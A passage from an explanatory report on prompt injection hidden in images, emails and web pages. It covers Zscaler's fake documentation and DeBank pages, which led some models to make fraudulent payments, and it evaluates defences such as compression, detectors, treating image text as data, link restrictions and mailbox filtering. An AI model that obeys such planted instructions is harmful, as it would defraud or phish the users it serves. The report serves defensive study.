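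The other campaigns targeted agents that browse the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler described two sets of malicious web pages that their owners had pushed up the search rankings. One page posed as documentation for Python software. Its hidden text told coding agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error and explained how to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. The attackers hid the text off the visible page or in metadata, so these pages did not depend on images either.

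Zscaler built its own agent and tested it on the pages with 26 language models. Four of them (15%), including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. This is the share of models that paid, not the share of attacks that succeed. The share of real agents that would pay could be well below 15% or above it, depending on how widely developers use those four models.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model made this mistake. An assistant that sees only a screenshot of a login page also lacks a reference, which makes it more vulnerable.

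These payments and wrong verdicts happened in Zscaler's own tests, and Mascellino reports no confirmed victims in this case either. Zscaler said the fake documentation site also tried to scam human developers, just as the emails Barracuda described contained a lure for people. In both cases the attackers could make money even if every AI model ignored the hidden instructions, so the campaigns' existence is weak evidence of how well those instructions work.

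Attackers have good reason to prefer text for now, since instructions are easier to hide in the text of an email or web page than in a picture. But the lack of images in these campaigns is weak evidence that nobody uses them, because searching an email's code would reveal all four hiding methods Barracuda described but miss an instruction drawn in an attached picture.

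## Defences from the image to the user

Defenders can stop an image-based attack at several points. Software can damage the payload or flag the image before the model receives it. If the payload gets through, the model may ignore it, the interface may block the attacker's link, or the user may check before typing a password. Researchers have mostly tested defences that work on the image or the model. They have published much less on defences that work on the model's answer, even though every phishing link has to appear there.

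### Damaging the payload

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern:

stored strength = q × round(c / q)

Here c is the original strength and q is the size of the rounding step, which is larger for fine patterns and low-quality files. If a pattern has a strength of zero and an attacker changes it by less than q/2, the file still stores zero, so the change is lost. Compression can therefore remove much of a perturbation payload. It does not remove black letters on a white page, because they differ too much from their background.

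Zhang and colleagues tested compression on images meant to make MiniGPT-4's answers positive. The images worked 44% of the time without a defence and 23% after compression, close to the 18% for unaltered images. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, also reduced the rate to 23%. The researchers write that adding random noise alone gave similar results, but their table shows the rate rising to 66%.

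The researchers then let the attacker adapt by concentrating the changes in a visible patch. The patch worked 54% of the time without a defence and 52% after JPEG compression, so compression gave almost no protection. DiffPure still cut the success rate to 25%. However, DiffPure relies on pictures resembling its generator's training data, so it may need retraining before it can handle share-price charts or screenshots. A person could notice the patch, and the researchers did not find a hidden attack that survives compression. They tested these defences only against attacks on the tone of answers, not against attacks involving links.

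Written payloads are harder to remove. When Chen and colleagues saved their attack images as low-quality JPEGs, the rate of exact tool calls fell from 47% to 21% on GPT-5.5 and to 24% on Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Halving the resolution and scaling the image back up reduced the rates to 4%, 25% and 57%. The researchers did not report how this affected answers to ordinary questions. Blurring that hides an attacker's line of text could also hide the small numbers on a chart's axis.

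A more selective method is to cover only the suspicious text. *Devil in the Lens* proposes a filter, TaCo-Guard, that does this before the model receives the picture. The timing matters because, as Liu and colleagues found with Qwen, the vision encoder can spread a command across the whole page. TaCo-Guard made attacks on wearable cameras less successful, but covering too much text can remove information the user needs. The filter also can't block a payload that contains no text.

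### Detecting altered images

Software can try to detect malicious images instead of repairing every image. Zhang and colleagues compared each image's vectors with those of flipped, blurred and compressed copies. An ordinary picture should keep similar vectors after such changes, while a finely tuned payload may not. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.86 for unaltered images and 0.61 for images altered for an attack, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the two groups overlapped so much that the method may not work there.

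In June 2026, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *DE-FIVE*, combined two tests into one score:

score = 0.2 × frequency score + 0.8 × vector score

The frequency score measures how an image's detail is divided between coarse and fine patterns, a balance that pixel changes can disturb. For the vector score, the software makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99% masked. It averages the copies' vectors and subtracts the vectors of the full image. A result close to the average for 32 known malicious images suggests an attack.

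Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE on images made with Zhang and colleagues' method, using two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3. Its AUROC was about 95% on both, meaning that a randomly chosen altered image would score higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 95% of the time. For images that promoted spam, the aim closest to phishing, the AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 was also 95%. The researchers chose the weights of 0.2 and 0.8 because they gave the best results, but weights of 0.1 and 0.9 did almost as well, so this choice does not explain the high AUROC.

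An AUROC does not tell a developer how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on the score at which the software raises an alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 95% might, for example, catch 88% of altered images and flag 12% of clean ones. If one image in 10,000 carried a payload, the share of alarms that were correct would be:

(0.0001 × 0.88) / (0.0001 × 0.88 + 0.9999 × 0.12) ≈ 0.07%

About 1,400 users would get an alarm for every payload the detector caught. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

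The test set also had 300 altered images but only 25 clean ones, so each clean image accounts for four percentage points of the false-alarm rate. The researchers paired every image with 20 questions, but the score depends only on the image, so the questions add no information about false alarms. The clean images were photographs from ImageNet, so charts and screenshots remain untested. The researchers also did not test written payloads or attackers who adapt. An attacker who knows the detector could search for pixel changes that steer the model and keep the score low.

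Retraining a detector on a known attack can make it flag legitimate content too. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes retraining a detector on the benchmark's own attack pages, which used pop-ups. The attack's success rate fell from 91.5% to zero on one web agent and from 87.0% to zero on another. But when legitimate notices replaced the malicious pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the first agent and to 76.7% on the second. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, so it would be a poor choice for an assistant whose users send screenshots of security alerts to ask whether they are genuine.

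Even a fairly low false-alarm rate can disrupt an agent that examines many pages. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that a small detector trained on both text and screenshots wrongly flagged 6.08% of harmless pages. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which covers text returned by an agent's tools, recommends converting such rates into blocked tasks. If false alarms were independent and any alarm stopped the work, the share of harmless ten-page tasks that the detector blocked would be:

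1 − (1 − 0.0608)¹⁰ ≈ 47%

*BrowseSafe++* also found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while doing a task. A model's ability to spot attacks is therefore poor evidence that it will resist them.

### Making the model treat image text as data

The easiest defence to add at the model is a standing instruction not to obey text in images. Chen and colleagues tried two versions, telling the model in one to treat such text as data and in the other to use a tool only when the user asked for it in their own message. They also had GPT-5-mini extract the image's text with OCR and gave this text to the main model alongside the image. The table shows how often their attack still produced the exact tool call it was meant to trigger.

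| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Treat image text as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| OCR text with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

The instructions helped a lot on Claude and Gemini but much less on GPT-5.5. Removing suspected injections from the OCR text worked less well than keeping all the text and adding a warning before and after it. One likely reason is that the main model still received the original image, including any injection the filter had removed from the text. The warnings probably matter a lot, because Liu and colleagues found that Qwen obeyed far more commands after OCR had turned them into ordinary text.

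Chen and colleagues tested these defences only with images made for the undefended models, so an attacker who adapted images to a defence might do better. They also did not report how much the defences interfered with normal use. For instance, an assistant that treats all image text as data might refuse to help someone follow a photographed setup card.

*SecPO* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to resist simulated injections, all of them in text. The Repeat-After-Me attack then failed on all three of its goals, even with 1,600 queries per case. It succeeded 77% to 100% of the time on the original model and on one with an earlier defence. After the training, accuracy on ordinary document questions fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 95.2%.

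This result is stronger evidence than the tests in the table, because the attack could adapt to the defended model. The type of training also matters. Training on harmless instructions in images made models easier to hijack in tests by Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, while training against attacks in text made Qwen harder to hijack through images. But the result covers only one open model and one method of attack, which aimed to trigger tool calls and obtain private details. It does not show whether the model would also refuse to add a link, or how it would respond to a perturbation payload.

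A developer can also intervene while the model is running. *AVERT* (2026) proposes inspecting and changing the model's internal activations to remove an injected behaviour, without first deciding whether the image is malicious. Its targets include text added to an answer, such as a phishing link. Such a defence must leave answers about clean images almost unchanged, because it runs on every image.

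Models are less likely to follow instructions in images than in text, which can help protect them from attacks in text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues turn untrusted text into an image before giving it to the model, while keeping the user's request as text. Converting the untrusted text to speech also worked. An assistant could use this method on emails like those in the Gemini and Copilot attacks, but it adds no protection when the attacker's instruction is already in an image.

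### Controlling links in the answer

Unlike defences at the image and the model, defences at the answer do not need to account for how each kind of payload works, because a phishing link always ends up as text that the interface can find. The interface is also ordinary software, so an instruction that steers the model cannot make it break a fixed rule. Microsoft (2025) uses fixed rules of this type to block known ways of stealing data through its assistants, and asks for the user's consent before some actions.

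One option is to check each link against a list of known phishing pages. This takes the user almost no effort, but a new page won't be on the list yet, and a fake login page on a large cloud provider's servers may benefit from the provider's good reputation. The interface can also show the full address instead of only the link text. This exposes a link that displays the broker's name but leads to an unrelated site. It helps less if the attacker has registered an address that differs from the real one by a letter, or if the user doesn't know the real one.

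A stricter interface would decide which links to make clickable by where they came from:

clickable = the user supplied the address, or it is on an approved list, or a trusted search returned it

The link in the chart example would fail all three tests. The rule has to block by default, because if it blocked only addresses that OCR found in the image, it would miss a perturbation payload, which makes the model write an address that doesn't appear in the image. The same rule could stop the interface from fetching images from unknown servers, which ChatGPT's interface did in ChatGPhish.

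The rule would sometimes block links that users want. Someone who photographs a concert poster, for example, may want to open the address printed on it. The interface could show that address as plain text for her to check and copy. Trusted searches can also return phishing pages, since attackers already try to raise their sites in search rankings. An attacker who knows the rule could instead make the model give a phone number or tell the user what to type into her browser. Software can easily find phone numbers too, but it would need a reliable list of genuine numbers to check them against.

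Marking the sentences that rest on untrusted content sounds like a good way to warn users, but it is hard to do for images. A developer could measure how much a sentence s depends on the image x by calculating its probability with and without it:

dependence = log P(s | question, x) − log P(s | question, no image)

A planted link would score highly for dependence on the image, but so would a correct statement that the share price fell in March, because both come from the chart. Most of a good answer about an image depends on the image, so the interface would mark nearly everything. The marks would be more useful in an email summary, where a warning about the user's account should be based on her account data and not on a stranger's message. The model should not place the marks itself, because the payload could influence them too.

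None of these controls stops bad advice in plain words, such as a recommendation to switch off two-factor authentication. It contains no address to check and can be worded in many ways. Software could flag any advice to disable a protection, but such advice is sometimes legitimate, for example when a user is moving her codes to a new phone. A second model could compare the answer with the question without receiving the image, so the image could not steer it directly. This model might flag advice about passwords in reply to a question about company shares. It would be less likely to flag the same advice in reply to a question about a login error, where it would seem relevant.

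### Filtering the mailbox

An email filter can stop an attack before an assistant processes the message. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced prompt-injection protection for Defender for Office 365, its email security service for organisations. Defender classes an email with an injection as high-confidence phishing and quarantines it. The feature is on by default for customers with Defender's Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5. It began as a preview, and Microsoft later postponed the general release from early September to early October. Administrators can report false alarms and allow particular messages. The announcement gives no rates for false alarms or missed attacks.

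The announcement also doesn't mention images. O365Reports' *Detect and Block AI Prompt Injection Attacks in Emails with Microsoft Defender* (2026) lists what the feature examines: the subject, the body and its code, hidden text, quoted and forwarded messages, and encoded passages. This list covers all four hiding methods used in the emails that Barracuda analysed, but it doesn't include images.

Other parts of Defender do inspect images. The service can find a QR code in an email's image, extract the address and check it, according to Microsoft's *MDO QR Code Phishing Datasheet*. In September, Microsoft (2026) wrote that Defender's mail filters can also take a picture of a message and run OCR on it. Microsoft did not say whether the prompt-injection feature uses the resulting text. If it does, the feature could catch plain lettering in a picture, but not payloads that OCR can't read.

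Defender may stop some of these emails without interpreting the image. Microsoft's September article describes a phishing campaign that used invisible characters to break up words such as "funding". Other signals, such as sender and link reputation, were enough to flag more than 99% of the messages. These signals would work equally well on an email with a payload in a picture, unless the attacker sent it from a trusted account, as in the Barracuda case. Microsoft's first rule for finding the invisible characters caused false alarms on harmless emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because those emojis use the same characters.

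Organisations can also keep external email away from the assistant. In July, Microsoft (2026) released a preview of a policy that stops Copilot from using messages from outside senders. This blocks every payload in those messages, including ones in images, but it also stops Copilot from summarising a customer's email. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) notes that the policy also covers messages that have already arrived and works without Plan 2. The article adds that Copilot can read shared mailboxes, which may be left unprotected if an organisation licenses Defender only for individual staff.

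### Making checks cheap for the user

A user who sees an alert in an assistant's answer can check it by opening the service's own app or typing the address she normally uses, rather than using the link or phone number in the alert. Asking the same assistant whether the link is safe doesn't count as a check, as the Bing Chat demonstration showed. If the app shows no unknown sign-in, the alert was probably false. Checking this way works against every type of payload, but it depends on users doing it.

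Checking is worthwhile for the user, in purely financial terms, if:

cost of checking < probability that the alert is fake × loss if it is

Suppose one security alert in 1,000 is fake and believing it would cost a user $500. Checking an alert by logging in to the service directly is then worth 50 cents to her, or one minute of her time at $30 an hour. If she has to find an old password and wait for a code, skipping the check may be reasonable. If the service's app is already on her phone and opens with a fingerprint, checking takes a few seconds. The assistant's interface could make checking easier with a button that opens the service's real security page, using an address from a fixed list instead of from the model's answer.

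Password managers check a page's address automatically, so the user doesn't have to. Passkeys go further by replacing the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device. When the user signs in, the website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it with the key for that site's address. A fake page at another address can't get a signature that works on the real site, even if it fools the user. Microsoft is making passkeys the default way to sign in through Entra ID, its identity service for organisations.

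Passkeys protect a login only if the service doesn't let an attacker use a weaker login method instead. If a broker still accepts passwords, the attacker can use the fake page to tell the user that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password. Passkeys also don't help a user who calls a fake support line and sends money, or who follows advice to install a malicious program.

### The chart with defences in place

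The table shows how each defence might affect the attack on the reader of the share-price chart and a variant in which the assistant advises her to turn off two-factor authentication at the broker.

| Defence | Planted login link | Planted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Forum or assistant compresses the chart | May remove pixel changes, but often leaves lettering | Same |
| Detector examines the chart | May flag pixel changes, but charts are untested | Same |
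| Model resists instructions in images | No link appears | No advice appears |
| Interface restricts links | Link appears but is not clickable | No effect |
| Defender filters email | No effect, since the chart came from a forum | No effect |
| Reader opens the broker's own app | She never reaches the fake page | App may warn her when she changes the setting |
| Broker accepts only passkeys | Fake page gets nothing it can reuse | Little left to weaken |

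Opening the app herself is the only one of these defences that the reader controls. The assistant's developer controls most of the others, and restricting links is probably the simplest of those to add because it doesn't require new training or judging the image. The broker can protect her without knowing which assistant she uses or where she found the chart.
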